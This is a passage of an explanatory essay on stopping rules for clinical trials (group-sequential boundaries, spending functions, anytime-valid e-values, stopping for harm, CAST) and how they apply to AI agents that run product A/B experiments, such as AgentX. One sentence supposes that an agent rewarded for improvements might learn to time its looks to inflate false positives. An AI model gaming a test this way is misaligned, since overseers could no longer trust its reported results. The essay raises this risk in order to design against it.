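| 3 | 2.41 (p = 0.016) | 2.63 (p = 0.009) | 3.00 (p = 0.003) |
| 4 | 2.41 (p = 0.016) | 2.28 (p = 0.023) | 3.00 (p = 0.003) |
| 5 | 2.41 (p = 0.016) | 2.04 (p = 0.041) | 1.96 (p = 0.05) |

Pocock's boundary is the same at every look, which makes early stopping relatively easy but means that a final result that would ordinarily count as significant may fall short. Pocock gives an example from a comparison of two drug combinations for lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. At the third of five looks the two were almost level, with tumours shrinking in 18 of 40 patients on one and 17 of 36 on the other. At the last look the figures were 23 of 67 and 31 of 59, which gives a p-value of about 0.04.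 That is below 0.05 but well above the boundary of 0.016, so Pocock called the difference interesting but inconclusive.

With five planned looks, the O'Brien–Fleming threshold at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k). It falls from 4.56 at the first look, where only an overwhelming difference can stop the trial, to 2.04 at the last, close to the ordinary 1.96. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) gives good reasons for being strict early on: few events have occurred, the first patients may not resemble later ones, and randomisation may not yet have balanced the groups.

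The Haybittle–Peto boundary requires a difference of about three standard errors at every interim look and the usual 1.96 at the end. The boundary is easy to explain, and its false positive rate is very slightly above 5 percent. FIELD, a large diabetes trial of a drug related to clofibrate, used it for up to five interim looks, according to *The need for a large-scale trial of fibrate therapy in diabetes*. Some trials set the interim threshold higher, at 3.3 or 3.5.

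With any of the three boundaries, a trial must be somewhat larger to keep the same chance of detecting a real effect. For a 90 percent chance with five looks, the maximum size grows by about a fifth under Pocock's boundary and by about 3 percent under O'Brien–Fleming. The small increase under O'Brien–Fleming has helped to make it popular.

### Spending the 5 percent

These boundaries assume that the looks are evenly spaced and that their number is known in advance. That assumption proved awkward in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which tested propranolol in 3,837 patients. Its monitoring board planned seven looks with an O'Brien–Fleming boundary. At the fifth look, the z-value came close to the boundary. At the sixth, it reached 2.82, against a threshold of 2.23, and after long discussion the trial stopped almost a year early.

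Critics then pointed out that the board had met by the calendar, so the looks were not separated by equal numbers of deaths. They also asked what would have happened if the board had wanted an extra meeting between the fifth and sixth looks, or a month after the sixth, since the boundary had no threshold for unplanned looks.

Lan and DeMets responded with the spending function. Instead of fixing the looks, the statisticians fix how much of the 5 percent the trial may have used up by the time any given fraction of its data has arrived. The fraction, t, might be the number of patients so far divided by the planned number, or deaths so far divided by the deaths expected by the end. Two common functions are:

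- Pocock type: 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)
- O'Brien–Fleming type: 4 − 4Φ(2.24/√t), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x

| Share of data so far | Spent, Pocock type | Spent, O'Brien–Fleming type |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.8% | 0.0015% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| 75% | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

Suppose a trial using the O'Brien–Fleming type has its first look halfway through. It can spend 0.3 percent, so the threshold is 2.96, the z-value that a useless treatment would pass 0.3 percent of the time. If the next look comes at 75 percent, the trial can spend another 1.6 percent. The statisticians set the second threshold so that a useless treatment would have a 1.6 percent chance of missing the first threshold and then passing the second. An extra look in between would take a share of that 1.6 percent.

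The thresholds can be frustrating. RALES, a trial of spironolactone for heart failure, had interim looks at 12, 24, 34 and 48 percent of its expected information. *Experience collecting interim data on mortality* gives the critical values for those looks as 6.38, 4.43, 3.67 and 3.04. By the fourth look, 304 patients on placebo and 241 on the drug had died. The z-value was 3.02, just 0.02 short of the threshold, so the trial continued. It stopped early for benefit after a later look.

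The looks don't have to be scheduled in advance, so someone could time them by watching the trend in the data. DeMets and Lan cite a worst-case analysis in which deliberate abuse doubled the false positive rate, though the harm was small with the usual spending functions. Few monitoring boards would try hard to exploit this. An agent rewarded for finding improvements might learn to do so without anyone intending it, so the operator should fix the schedule beforehand or let other software decide when to look.

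### Stopping because success is out of reach

A trial can also stop for futility, when it has little chance of showing a benefit even if it continues to the end. Another of the Coronary Drug Project's treatments, a low dose of oestrogen, is an example. By February 1973, 219 of 1,101 men on oestrogen had died (19.9 percent), compared with 525 of 2,789 on placebo (18.8 percent). Chance could easily explain that difference, so the data did not show that the drug was killing people.

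The committee worked out how few deaths the oestrogen group could have for oestrogen to be significantly better than placebo by the planned end of the trial. It projected 670 deaths on placebo by then, so the oestrogen group could have no more than 232. That allowed only 13 more deaths among the group's 882 survivors, or 1.5 percent of them, while 6.4 percent of the surviving placebo patients were likely to die over the same period. The committee stopped the oestrogen part of the trial, partly for this reason and partly because the oestrogen group had more blood clots and more deaths from cancer.

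Most modern versions of this calculation estimate the probability of eventual success given the results so far. In AIM-HIGH, a trial that added niacin to patients' existing treatment, the monitoring board estimated this probability at less than 1 in 10,000, MDedge reported. But an expert invited to discuss the results said doctors should not change their practice based on an "underpowered study." Stopping for futility saves time and spares participants, but it can leave open whether a treatment has a small benefit.

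A futility rule can be binding or non-binding. Stopping for futility ends some trials that would otherwise have recovered by luck and produced a false positive. If the rule is binding, the statisticians account for this by slightly lowering the threshold for success. The board must then follow the rule, because continuing would push the false positive rate above 5 percent. If the rule is non-binding, the statisticians set the threshold as if the rule did not exist, so the board can ignore it and still keep the false positive rate within 5 percent.

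The gain from a binding rule may be tiny. Suppose a trial has one futility look halfway through and stops if the treatment is behind. Of the useless treatments that would have gone on to a false success, only about 1 in 80 would be behind at that point. An operator could program an agent to obey a binding rule exactly, but people at the company might still restart an experiment they favour, so it is usually worth giving up the small gain and using a non-binding rule.

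### Tests that allow any number of looks

Using a spending function still requires a rough estimate of when the experiment will end. An anytime-valid test doesn't require one, because its false positive rate stays within the chosen limit however often anyone checks the data and whenever they stop.

Sokolova and Sokolov explain such tests as a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and doubts that the treatment is useless. Participants arrive in pairs, one in each group. Before each pair's results come in, the gambler stakes a fraction λ of the money on the treated person doing better. If the treated person succeeds and the other fails, the money grows by a factor of 1 + λ. If the reverse happens, it shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ. If both succeed or both fail, nothing changes. After n pairs the gambler has

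E = (1 + λD₁) × (1 + λD₂) × … × (1 + λDₙ)

where D is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. If the treatment has no effect, wins and losses are equally likely and the game is fair, so the expected value of E stays at 1. Getting rich would be evidence that the treatment does something.

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* gives the general definition of an e-value, which is a quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 when there is no effect. An e-process is an e-value that is updated as data arrive, like the gambler's running total. Ville's inequality, a 1939 result, limits the chance that an e-process ever reaches 1/α to at most α when there is no effect. For a 5 percent false positive rate, researchers can therefore declare an effect whenever the gambler's money reaches 20 dollars.

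Suppose the gambler starts with 1 dollar and plans to walk away on reaching 20 dollars. In a fair game with no borrowing, no plan for when to stop can raise the expected amount above 1 dollar. The chance of reaching 20 dollars therefore can't be more than 1 in 20, because a higher chance would push the expected amount above 1 dollar. This limit holds for any number of looks at the data, so an agent gains no unfair advantage by checking constantly or choosing when to stop.

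The gambler does have to place each bet before seeing its result, and the size of the bets matters too. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulated trial, the treatment raised the success rate from 30 to 45 percent, and the threshold was 40 dollars because they allowed only 2.5 percent false positives. Staking 31 percent of the money each time detected the effect in 72 percent of trials. Staking 10 percent detected it in only 12 percent, because the money grew too slowly, and staking 50 percent detected it in 59 percent, because losses shrank the money too much. The false positive rate stayed below the target in every case, so a bad choice of bets makes a real effect easier to miss but doesn't produce too many false positives. The plan should still fix the bets in advance.

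E-processes can also give a range of plausible effects. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* describes such a range, called a confidence sequence. Researchers can build one by running a separate e-process against every possible effect size and keeping the sizes whose e-process is still below the threshold. A 95 percent confidence sequence has at least a 95 percent chance of containing the true effect at all looks simultaneously, while an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval has that chance only at a single look.

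E-values also let an agent combine evidence from successive experiments. Suppose an agent finishes an experiment with an e-value of 5 and runs another because the first looked promising. If the second tests the same claim on new people and gives an e-value of 4, the agent can multiply the two to get 20, which is significant at the 5 percent level. With ordinary p-values, extending an experiment because it nearly worked is a common way to get a false positive. The claim must stay the same, though, so an agent that tests for an effect on cancellations, then complaints, then chat ratings cannot combine the results this way.

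### An agent that checks 720 times

Suppose the grocery service's agent tests a new checkout page for 30 days and checks the result every hour, for a total of 720 looks. Now, 10 percent of visitors place an order, and the operator wants a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise to 10.5 percent. A single test at the end would need about 77,000 visitors in each group.

Under the naive rule, the agent stops as soon as z passes 1.96 in either direction. Interpolation from Pocock's figures gives a page that makes no difference about a 51 percent chance of producing a false positive within the month. The chance is already about 19 percent after ten hours and 37 percent after 100, so the agent may well announce a winner or a loser before the first weekend.

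An O'Brien–Fleming spending function sets the threshold so high in the first hours that no realistic result could pass it. The threshold falls to about 4.6 after a week, 3.1 after 15 days and 2.2 at the end. The false positive rate returns to 5 percent, and the maximum number of visitors rises by only about 5 percent.

An anytime-valid test requires stronger evidence. One common version averages the evidence over many possible effect sizes. If the operator tunes it to be most sensitive around the planned end, the threshold is about 3.3 after a quarter of the planned data and about 3.0 at the end. These calculations assume that chance fluctuations are normally distributed, which is reasonable with so many visitors.

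| Rule | False positive rate | Visitors per group for a 90% chance of detecting the rise | Average visitors per group if the rise is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at the end | 5% | 77,000 | 77,000 |
| Hourly, naive | About 51% | Not comparable | Not comparable |
| Hourly, spending function | 5% | 82,000 | 53,000 |
| Hourly, anytime-valid | At most 5% | 119,000 | 63,000 |

If the new page really works, both valid methods finish sooner on average than the single test. They take longer mainly when the page makes little or no difference, because those experiments usually run to the maximum. If the service cannot get more than 77,000 visitors per group in a month, the spending function has about an 88 percent chance of detecting the rise, while the anytime-valid test has about 70 percent. The anytime-valid test would need about 46 days to get back to 90 percent.

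Sokolova and Sokolov found a similar gap. With 20 looks, an O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary detected the effect in 86 percent of simulated trials and the e-process in 72 percent. They also report that the order reverses with a look after every pair of patients, where the boundary detected the effect in only 10 percent of trials and the e-process in 75 percent.

That reversal is probably a fault in the simulation. The boundary used an estimate of the standard error that becomes zero if, after two pairs, both treated patients have succeeded and both control patients have failed. The z-value is then infinite and passes any threshold. This happens in 4.4 percent of trials with no effect and 9.9 percent of trials with the assumed effect. Those rates nearly equal the boundary's reported false positive rate (4.3 percent) and detection rate (10 percent). The reported average length also matches what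 we would expect if a tenth of the trials stopped after two pairs and the rest ran to the end.

Frequent looking alone is therefore a fairly weak reason to use an anytime-valid test. If the operator knows when the experiment will end, a spending function handles hourly looks with less loss of power. But it has used its full 5 percent error allowance by hour 720, leaving none for an agent that extends the experiment by two weeks. An anytime-valid test can continue past that point, so it suits an agent that decides for itself when to stop.

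### Early winners look better than they are

A valid boundary controls how often a trial shows an effect that isn't there, but the estimate of a real effect can still be too large. When a trial stops early for benefit, chance has usually made the treatment look better than it is, as it does for the best of the agent's 20 web pages.

In the CHARM programme, which tested candesartan in 7,599 patients with heart failure, the apparent reduction in deaths shrank as the trial continued. At the monitoring board's second look, the death rate was 37 percent lower on the drug than on placebo. At the fourth, it was 24 percent lower, with 260 deaths against 339, and the result crossed the planned stopping boundary. The board let the trial continue because follow-up was still short, data on the primary outcome were incomplete, and the members knew that early results often exaggerate a benefit. At the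 end, the death rate was 9 percent lower and the difference just missed statistical significance, although the drug clearly reduced the primary outcome, which combined cardiovascular deaths with hospital stays for heart failure.

Continuing a trial past a boundary for benefit, as here, does not raise the false positive rate, because it only makes success harder to declare, but it does keep patients on placebo for longer. Luck may not fully explain why the benefit faded. Nearly all of the reduction in cardiovascular deaths came in the first year of treatment, so the early looks, which contained mostly first-year results, may have shown a real benefit that did not keep growing.

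*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known attempt to measure the problem. It compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with other trials that addressed the same questions and had not. *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial*, which describes the design of a follow-up study, puts the average overstatement of the treatment effect at about 30 percent.

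In a letter to the journal, the statisticians Berry, Carlin and Connor objected that there was no "substantive bias" in the estimates. Part of the disagreement is about which trials to average over. If 100 identical trials test a drug that works moderately well, those that overestimate its effect by chance tend to stop early, and the rest slightly underestimate it on average. The average over all 100 is close to the truth, and comparing the stopped trials with the rest makes the bias look larger than it is. But a doctor who reads about one trial that stopped early is probably reading an overestimate. Bassler, Montori and colleagues (2013), in *Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early for benefit*, maintained that the overestimation is real and may be large when a trial has recorded few events.

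A simulation supports them on small trials and the critics on large ones. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials with known drug effects. In trials typical of those that stop early, with about 72 events such as strokes or blood clots, the median reduction in risk appeared to be 55 percent when it was really 39 percent. In much larger trials that stopped early, with nearly 600 events, it appeared to be 28 percent when it was really 26 percent. The smaller trials that ran to their planned end and found a significant benefit also exaggerated it, though by much less. The errors from early stopping were mostly in the size of the effect rather than its direction, since the drug was actually harmful in fewer than 1 percent of the trials that stopped for benefit.

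These figures depend on guesses about how often new drugs work, and the exaggeration grew when Liu and Garrison assumed that fewer do. That matters for agents, which can try many ideas that people would think too unlikely to test. An operator who only needs to know which of two pages is better can accept an early answer. An operator who needs to know how much better, for example to decide whether the new page is worth its running costs, should test the winning page again on new visitors or keep collecting data after the boundary is crossed.

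### Valid tests of the wrong thing

A spending function or an anytime-valid test sets stricter thresholds, so an agent can check its results as often as it likes and still keep the false positive rate under a chosen limit. That guarantee covers only one comparison. *Mitigating the Winner's Curse While Controlling Multiplicity* simulated trials of six doses, none of which had an effect above the required margin. When the analysis followed whichever dose looked best without adjusting for that choice, the false positive rate was 7.26 percent, even with an anytime boundary. The same problem is larger when an agent runs many experiments.

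A test also cannot show whether the agent is measuring the right outcome. Suppose the new checkout page raises orders by pre-ticking a box that adds a weekly delivery. The rise is real, and more data will make it more certain, but many of those customers did not want what they ordered. DeMets and Lan describe a similar possibility in a trial of an AIDS drug, where the results might cross the boundary for delaying the disease while deaths moved in the wrong direction. They thought it might then be prudent to continue the trial.

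A valid test can also give a misleading result when conditions change. Suppose the page raises the order rate by 1 percentage point on weekdays and lowers it by 2.5 points at weekends, so the effects cancel out over a full week. An agent that starts on Monday and stops on Friday may correctly find a weekday benefit and then adopt a page that has no overall effect. The operator can prevent this particular mistake by requiring tests to run for whole weeks, but only if it anticipates the weekend effect. A page that people click on because it is new would need a longer minimum test.

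The hardest case is an effect that appears late. When the Coronary Drug Project ended, its researchers found no evidence that niacin reduced deaths. A later follow-up, covering about 15 years, found that 52.0 percent of the niacin group had died, compared with 58.2 percent of the placebo group (z = 3.52). It is uncertain whether niacin caused the difference, particularly after the disappointing result of AIM-HIGH. But if it did, no interim analysis could have detected most of the benefit, because the deaths had not happened yet.

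The refund experiment has a milder version of the same delay. An hourly check would find no completed 28-day results in the first four weeks. An agent enrolling 13 customers an hour would enroll all 8,600 before the first reached day 28.

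## Stopping for harm

Boundaries like O'Brien–Fleming make it hard to announce a benefit too soon. FDA advises that monitoring boards should usually require less proof to stop a trial for harm than to stop it for benefit. Under an equal standard, a board would have to wait until it was just as sure that a treatment was killing people.

### Why harm needs less proof

Stopping a trial of a new drug for a harm that isn't real usually does less damage than stopping it for a benefit that isn't real. Patients lose a drug that might have helped them, but they keep whatever treatment they had before. If the board stops for a false benefit, doctors may give a useless drug to thousands of people for years, as could have happened with clofibrate.

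To become surer that a tablet causes strokes, a board has to wait for more participants to have them. The participants accepted an uncertain risk when they joined, but they didn't agree to go on being injured to lower a p-value from 0.03 to 0.001.

Doctors don't need proof that a new drug is harmful to withhold it if it probably doesn't help. *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials* (DeMets, Pocock and Julian, 1999) gives the example of CONSENSUS-II, which tested enalapril injections in 6,090 people who had just had heart attacks. After six months, 11.0 percent of the enalapril group had died, compared with 10.2 percent of the placebo group. Chance could easily explain the difference, but the results ruled out a benefit, and doctors were not routinely giving the injections. The board recommended stopping the trial without knowing whether the injections were harmful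 or just ineffective.

An asymmetric statistical boundary applies this reasoning by setting a lower threshold for harm than for benefit. MERIT-HF tested metoprolol for heart failure, where doctors had feared that drugs of its type were dangerous. The board needed a difference of 3.5 standard errors to stop for benefit at every interim look. It needed only 2.6 to stop for harm at first, falling to 2.3 by the end. The trial crossed the boundary for benefit halfway through.

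The argument weakens when people outside the trial already use the treatment or badly want it. A small early trial had suggested that vesnarinone, another heart failure drug, cut deaths by more than half. In the larger trial that followed, more patients began dying on the drug than on placebo. The board let the trial continue long after a benefit had become unlikely, and by the end 292 of 1,275 patients on the higher dose had died, against 242 of 1,283 on placebo. If the board had stopped the trial when the drug only looked disappointing, many doctors would have kept believing the first trial. DeMets and colleagues therefore recommend a lower threshold for stopping for harm when a therapy is not yet in general use.

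How much evidence of harm should stop an agent's experiment depends on whether the feature is already in wide use. If an agent is testing a new checkout page that nobody outside the experiment has seen, a fairly weak sign of harm is enough reason to drop the page. But an agent might also study a feature that millions of customers already have by switching it off for a few of them. Ending that experiment at the first sign that the feature is harmful would leave everyone else with the feature and little evidence against it.

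### False alarms

A low threshold for harm will sometimes end a good experiment by chance. Early in ISIS-1, a trial of atenolol after heart attacks, deaths on the drug were two standard deviations worse than on placebo. The board let the trial continue, and with 16,000 patients the drug turned out to reduce deaths by 15 percent. In HERS, a trial of hormone therapy in women with heart disease, the treated group had 1.8 times the risk of coronary disease after one year. By four years the risks were almost equal.

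Such reversals should be rare when a single measure captures both benefit and harm, because chance results mostly stop treatments that have little or no benefit. If a board looks at the data five times and stops whenever the treatment is behind by 1.96 standard errors, it will wrongly stop about 7 percent of treatments that have no effect. But if a treatment works well enough for the trial to have a 90 percent chance of detecting it, the board will stop it less than once in 2,500 trials.

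The objection is stronger when a board watches many separate harms. A tablet that prevents heart attacks may have no effect on strokes, rashes or kidney failure, yet each can look worse by chance. With ten independent safety measures and a single look, the chance that at least one will be worse by 1.96 standard errors or more is 22 percent. Raising the threshold to 2.6 lowers that chance to below 5 percent.

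A harm rule can require less evidence than a benefit rule and still require a lot. The trial of rehabilitation services described in *Statistical analysis plan for the stepped wedge clinical trial Healing Right Way* had no formal rule for stopping early for success. For safety, its board used a guide of serious adverse events three standard errors above the control condition.

An alarm can also lead to a milder response than abandoning the experiment. FDA suggests that a board might exclude the patients most at risk, lower the dose or warn participants. Software operators often have an even easier option, which is to pause the experiment for a day while someone checks the data.

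### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People whose hearts produce frequent extra beats after a heart attack are more likely to die. In the 1980s, many doctors believed that suppressing the extra beats with drugs would save lives, and they were already prescribing two such drugs, encainide and flecainide. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this belief with those two drugs and a third, moricizine.

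*The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, by DeMets and Friedman, describes how the board prepared. The investigators had planned to test only for benefit, with a 5 percent false positive rate in that direction. In March 1987, three months before the first patient enrolled, the board tightened this to 2.5 percent and added a symmetric boundary for harm at the same level. Its members did not expect to need the harm boundary, and they called it "advisory" because they did not want to be bound by it.

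The board also chose to see the treatment groups under code, to stay objective, but kept the right to break the code at any time. In September 1988 it saw that 3 of 576 patients on "Drug X" had died suddenly, compared with 19 of 571 on "Drug Y." If the treatments made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about once in 1,200 trials. But 22 deaths were only about 5 percent of the number expected in the trial, which was meant to study long-term use. The board did not break the code, made no recommendation and planned to meet again in six months.

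The members didn't know whether the drugs were preventing most sudden deaths or causing them. It was reasonable to wait for more evidence of a benefit, but harm would have justified acting on less, and they couldn't apply that lower standard without knowing which group got the drugs. That is a good reason not to use such codes when reviewing an agent's experiment, or at least to break them as soon as a difference this large appears between the groups.

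Stopping such a major trial in September could still have caused problems, because the board's evidence for stopping later weakened. Once hospitals had reported all the deaths up to that point, the count was 10 against 22, which was worrying but no longer past the boundary.

In January 1989 the centre that handled the data warned the sponsor that the results had become more extreme. The board unblinded the treatment groups for a conference call on 2 March. It asked staff to check that the treatment labels had not been swapped and to search the hospitals for unreported deaths. The board met in mid-April, when only about 15 percent of the expected deaths had occurred. The results had crossed the boundary for harm, and the board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide.

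The April figures below come from the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), and the others from DeMets and Friedman.

| Data | Outcome | On drug | On placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1988, as the board saw them | Sudden deaths, all three drugs | 19 of 571 | 3 of 576 |
| September 1988, with late reports added | Sudden deaths, all three drugs | 22 | 10 |
| April 1989, encainide and flecainide | Arrhythmic deaths and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
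| April 1989, encainide and flecainide | All deaths | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| Final count, encainide and flecainide | All deaths and cardiac arrests | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

The final count includes eight people whom doctors resuscitated, although some accounts, such as Journal Watch (1991), describe all 89 as deaths.

The moricizine trial continued because early results slightly favoured the drug. But the board had noticed that more patients than expected seemed to die during the run-in, when everyone tried the drugs before randomisation, so the redesigned trial gave some patients a placebo in those first two weeks. By July 1991, 15 patients had died suddenly on moricizine during the run-in, compared with 3 on placebo. The board recommended stopping both this early phase and the main comparison, which had less than a 10 percent chance of ever showing a benefit.

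### Better rhythms and more deaths

The drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, as doctors expected. CAST randomised patients only after one of the drugs had cut their extra beats by at least 80 percent, so anyone judging the treatment by rhythm alone would have called it a success in all of them.

Heart rhythm was a surrogate measure, a quick or convenient stand-in for the outcome people care about. Surrogates can mislead even when they predict the outcome well. A badly damaged heart might produce extra beats and also be more likely to stop, and removing the beats would not repair the damage. A drug can also cause harm that the surrogate doesn't measure.

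Anderson, Cody and colleagues describe a result similar to CAST's in PROMISE, a trial of milrinone for severe heart failure. Earlier studies had found that the drug improved heart function and exercise performance, but in PROMISE 30 percent of patients on milrinone died, compared with 24 percent on placebo.

An experimenting agent depends heavily on surrogates because it needs results quickly. It can measure clicks within seconds and viewing time within days, but it may take a year to learn whether people are glad they used the product. Surrogates can also mislead when used as guardrail metrics. If CAST had checked only for worsening heart rhythm in patients who had responded well, the drugs could have looked safe while patients died. At least one guardrail has to measure the harm itself, even if that slows the experiment.

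### Boundaries as guides

CAST's board was typical in treating its boundary for harm as advice. Boards often know things that the boundary's formula leaves out. CARET, a trial of beta-carotene and vitamin A in smokers and asbestos workers, had not met its stopping criteria when its board recommended ending treatment 21 months early. Lung cancer was more common in the treated group, and a Finnish trial had just found much the same thing. The two results were hard to dismiss together, though neither was overwhelming alone.

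A board can also let a trial continue after it crosses a boundary. DeMets, Furberg and Friedman report in *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention* that HERS crossed its boundary for blood clots in its middle years. The board advised the trial's leaders to tell every participant, change the protocol to reduce the risk, and publish the clot data while the trial went on. Clots were a known harm that doctors could try to prevent, and the trial had not yet answered its main question about heart disease.

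Some boards have no numerical boundary. *When enough is enough* describes FEAST, an African trial of rapid fluid treatment for critically ill children, whose protocol required only "proof beyond reasonable doubt" that one treatment was better. That gives a board a lot of freedom, including to talk itself out of acting. Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues (2016) complain in *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial* that stopping guidelines are often vague or missing, and want investigators to consider beforehand how to weigh a treatment's benefits against its hazards.

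The operator of an agent's experiment can have software pause it when it crosses a boundary and then have people decide whether to restart it, so the pause doesn't have to wait for their judgment. A trial can't easily do this, because patients may be halfway through a course of treatment and suddenly stopping a drug can be dangerous. Most changes to a web page can be paused without such risks.

### Events that no boundary fits

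A stopping boundary compares counts, so it is little help with a serious, unexpected event that has happened once. Waiting for more cases would be a poor plan. Seeing no cases is also weak reassurance, because if 4,300 customers go through an experiment without a particular injury, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,400.

In drug trials, people read such cases individually. FDA recommends that the monitoring board not routinely review every adverse event one by one, though it may choose to review the serious ones. The sponsor's safety staff can examine a case and decide whether it is one of the few kinds of event, such as agranulocytosis, that can implicate a drug after a single occurrence. If it isn't, they usually have to ask the board or another independent body to compare the treatment groups.

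Comparing reported harms between groups can also mislead. Morain, O'Rourke and colleagues warn in *Decisions About Early Termination* that one group may report more adverse events only because staff are in touch with it more often. Likewise, an agent that messages customers after each delivery will hear about more broken eggs than one that doesn't.

An operator can often trace the cause of a harm better than a doctor can. If an agent's experiment charges a customer twice for the same order, a reviewer should be able to tell from the logs which code did it and whether the control group could have had the same fault, without waiting for a second case. Getting the case to a reviewer is harder, because the complaint will probably go to a help desk whose staff don't know about the experiment.

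### AgentX

AgentX runs experiments on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, to improve the system that chooses what people see. Lao, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentX* that three copies of it worked through 374 ideas in three weeks. A review stage passed 106 of them. AgentX wrote the code and launched experiments for 100 of those, and 10 did well enough to qualify for release to everyone. Changes to the main feed raised the time people spent in the app by a total of 0.561 percent.

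One part of the system proposes ideas, another writes code and a third evaluates the results. People still review the ideas, create each A/B experiment on the platform and authorise the rollout. The review stage mostly filtered out ideas that couldn't run. About 65 percent of rejections were because another experiment was already using the same setting or traffic, and only 1.2 percent were for a weak hypothesis, a risk to a guardrail metric or a likely null result.

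AgentX may alter only the settings on a whitelist, which keeps it away from the controls that run the service. Each change then goes to a small share of traffic first, called a canary release, and the system monitors it for a minimum period before expanding the rollout. If monitoring finds instability, the rollout stops. This resembles giving a new drug to a few volunteers before recruiting hundreds, but it is better at catching crashes than at catching changes that slowly make people miserable.

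Once it has enough data, AgentX gives a verdict of KEEP, EXTEND or DISCARD. KEEP requires a statistically significant improvement of at least a minimum size in the main measure, with no unacceptable damage to the guardrail metrics. EXTEND means the experiment needs more time. DISCARD covers both changes that did nothing and changes that hurt something. AgentX records the reason so that it can avoid similar ideas later, but a monitoring board would treat those two outcomes very differently, because people who took a dangerous drug may need medical follow-up that people who took a useless one do not.

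### Three principles for guardrails

Lao and colleagues set out three principles for AgentX's guardrails. They want to catch changes that do real damage without rejecting good ones because of noise. Noise is a fair concern, since with ten guardrails the chance of a false alarm is 22 percent.

Under the first principle, each business area has its own guardrails. An e-commerce experiment is checked mainly against e-commerce measures, plus a few that cover stability across the whole app. Using fewer guardrails reduces false alarms. A drug trial cannot restrict its monitoring this way, because a heart drug can also cause cancer. The Coronary Drug Project stopped low-dose oestrogen partly because of cancer deaths and blood clots. Trials limit false alarms by setting formal boundaries for only a few outcomes, while the board still reads a summary of every serious adverse event by group. AgentX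 could similarly let a few measures trigger a veto and show people the rest.

The second principle replaces vetoes on single measures with a composite score of several business objectives, so a gain on one can offset a loss on another. Monitoring boards also weigh harms against benefits. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* points out that adverse events become less acceptable as the likely benefit shrinks, which implies that a larger benefit can justify more of them. But the patients who risk side effects also stand to gain. On an app, the gain may go to the company or to other users instead, as when advertising revenue rises while a teenager's feed gets worse.

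*AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes a system that chooses improvements to a gaming-community app run by the Chinese company NetEase. The system sets a maximum permitted fall for each protected metric and discards any change that exceeds one of these limits, however large the gain. It applies this rule to recorded data before any user sees the change, so a mistaken veto loses only an idea and some computing time. Engineers then decide what to test on real users.

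Another system at Kuaishou combines the two approaches. Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, treat guardrails as hard limits when choosing a strategy to test. After the test they calculate

utility = weighted gains − λ × weighted guardrail losses

where λ sets how heavily losses count. A guardrail that improves earns nothing, so it can't cancel out one that falls. But a gain elsewhere can. With equal weights and λ set at 2, a 4 percent rise in sales would pay for a 2 percent fall in a guardrail metric.

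Noisy measurements are a weak reason to use a composite score of this kind. If letting each measure trigger a stop on its own produces too many false alarms, the operator can raise the thresholds, as a trial with ten safety measures would. Even perfect measurement would not settle whether a gain should be allowed to offset a loss.

AgentX's third principle is that most thresholds should alert people instead of blocking a change. Severe deterioration still blocks the change. Moderate deterioration sends it to human review, where it can go ahead as an exception if the benefit is large enough. Some measures are only monitored. The instructions are stricter for experiments that cover both of Kuaishou's apps, where a guardrail violation on either app rules out KEEP.

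This is close to CAST's advisory boundary, and the reasons for it are similar. FDA even allows for something like the exception. If a treatment seems to be working, a board may want firmer evidence of a possible harm before stopping the trial. But the board would be waiting to measure the harm better and weigh it. Its members also have no stake in the drug's success, whereas the people reviewing an AgentX exception may well have wanted the gain.

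AgentX was sensibly cautious in one of its own experiments, much as a trial board is when it lowers a dose after a few worrying cases. It tried promoting videos that people shared, saved or replayed. User watch time rose by 0.021 percent, but the number of active devices fell by 0.023 percent, and people aged 18 to 30 used the app slightly less. None of these differences was clearly more than noise. AgentX concluded that the promotion might be favoring clickbait and redesigned the change to boost only videos above a quality threshold. In the second test, user watch time rose by 0.071 percent and the guardrail metrics held steady.

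AgentX was still trying to raise viewing time, though. Lao and colleagues recognise that a change can improve an internal score while hurting people's long-term experience, so they insist on tests with real users. But viewing time over a few weeks is also only a surrogate for that experience, and it will be very high for someone who can't stop watching.

### A halting rule for one experiment

The grocery delivery service often runs out of items. It currently leaves out the missing item and refunds the customer. Its agent proposes sending the closest substitute instead, and will run an experiment to find out whether customers prefer this.

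The plan measures the share of customers who order again within 28 days, which is now 60 percent. With 12,500 customers in each group, the experiment has a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise to 62 percent. The plan doesn't use the share of orders that arrive complete, because substitution is bound to raise it even if the substitutes are poor, such as tea for coffee. The service excludes anyone who has registered a food allergy.

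| Finding | What happens | Can more repeat orders make up for it? |
|---|---|---|
| A customer with a registered allergy receives a substitute | Software turns off substitution for everyone after one case | No |
| The service charges a customer more than they approved | Software turns off substitution for everyone after one case | No |
| Someone reports an illness or injury that a substitute may have caused | Software pauses substitution and a reviewer investigates | No, unless the reviewer rules out a link |
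| Refund requests are higher by 2.12 standard errors at any of five looks | Enrolment pauses and the reviewer decides whether to resume | Yes, for a rise of up to 1 percentage point |
| Repeat orders are lower by 2.12 standard errors at any of five looks | The experiment ends, unless the reviewer finds a fault in the data | There is no gain to weigh |
| Customers rate more substitutes as poor matches | The reviewer sees the figures at each look | Yes |

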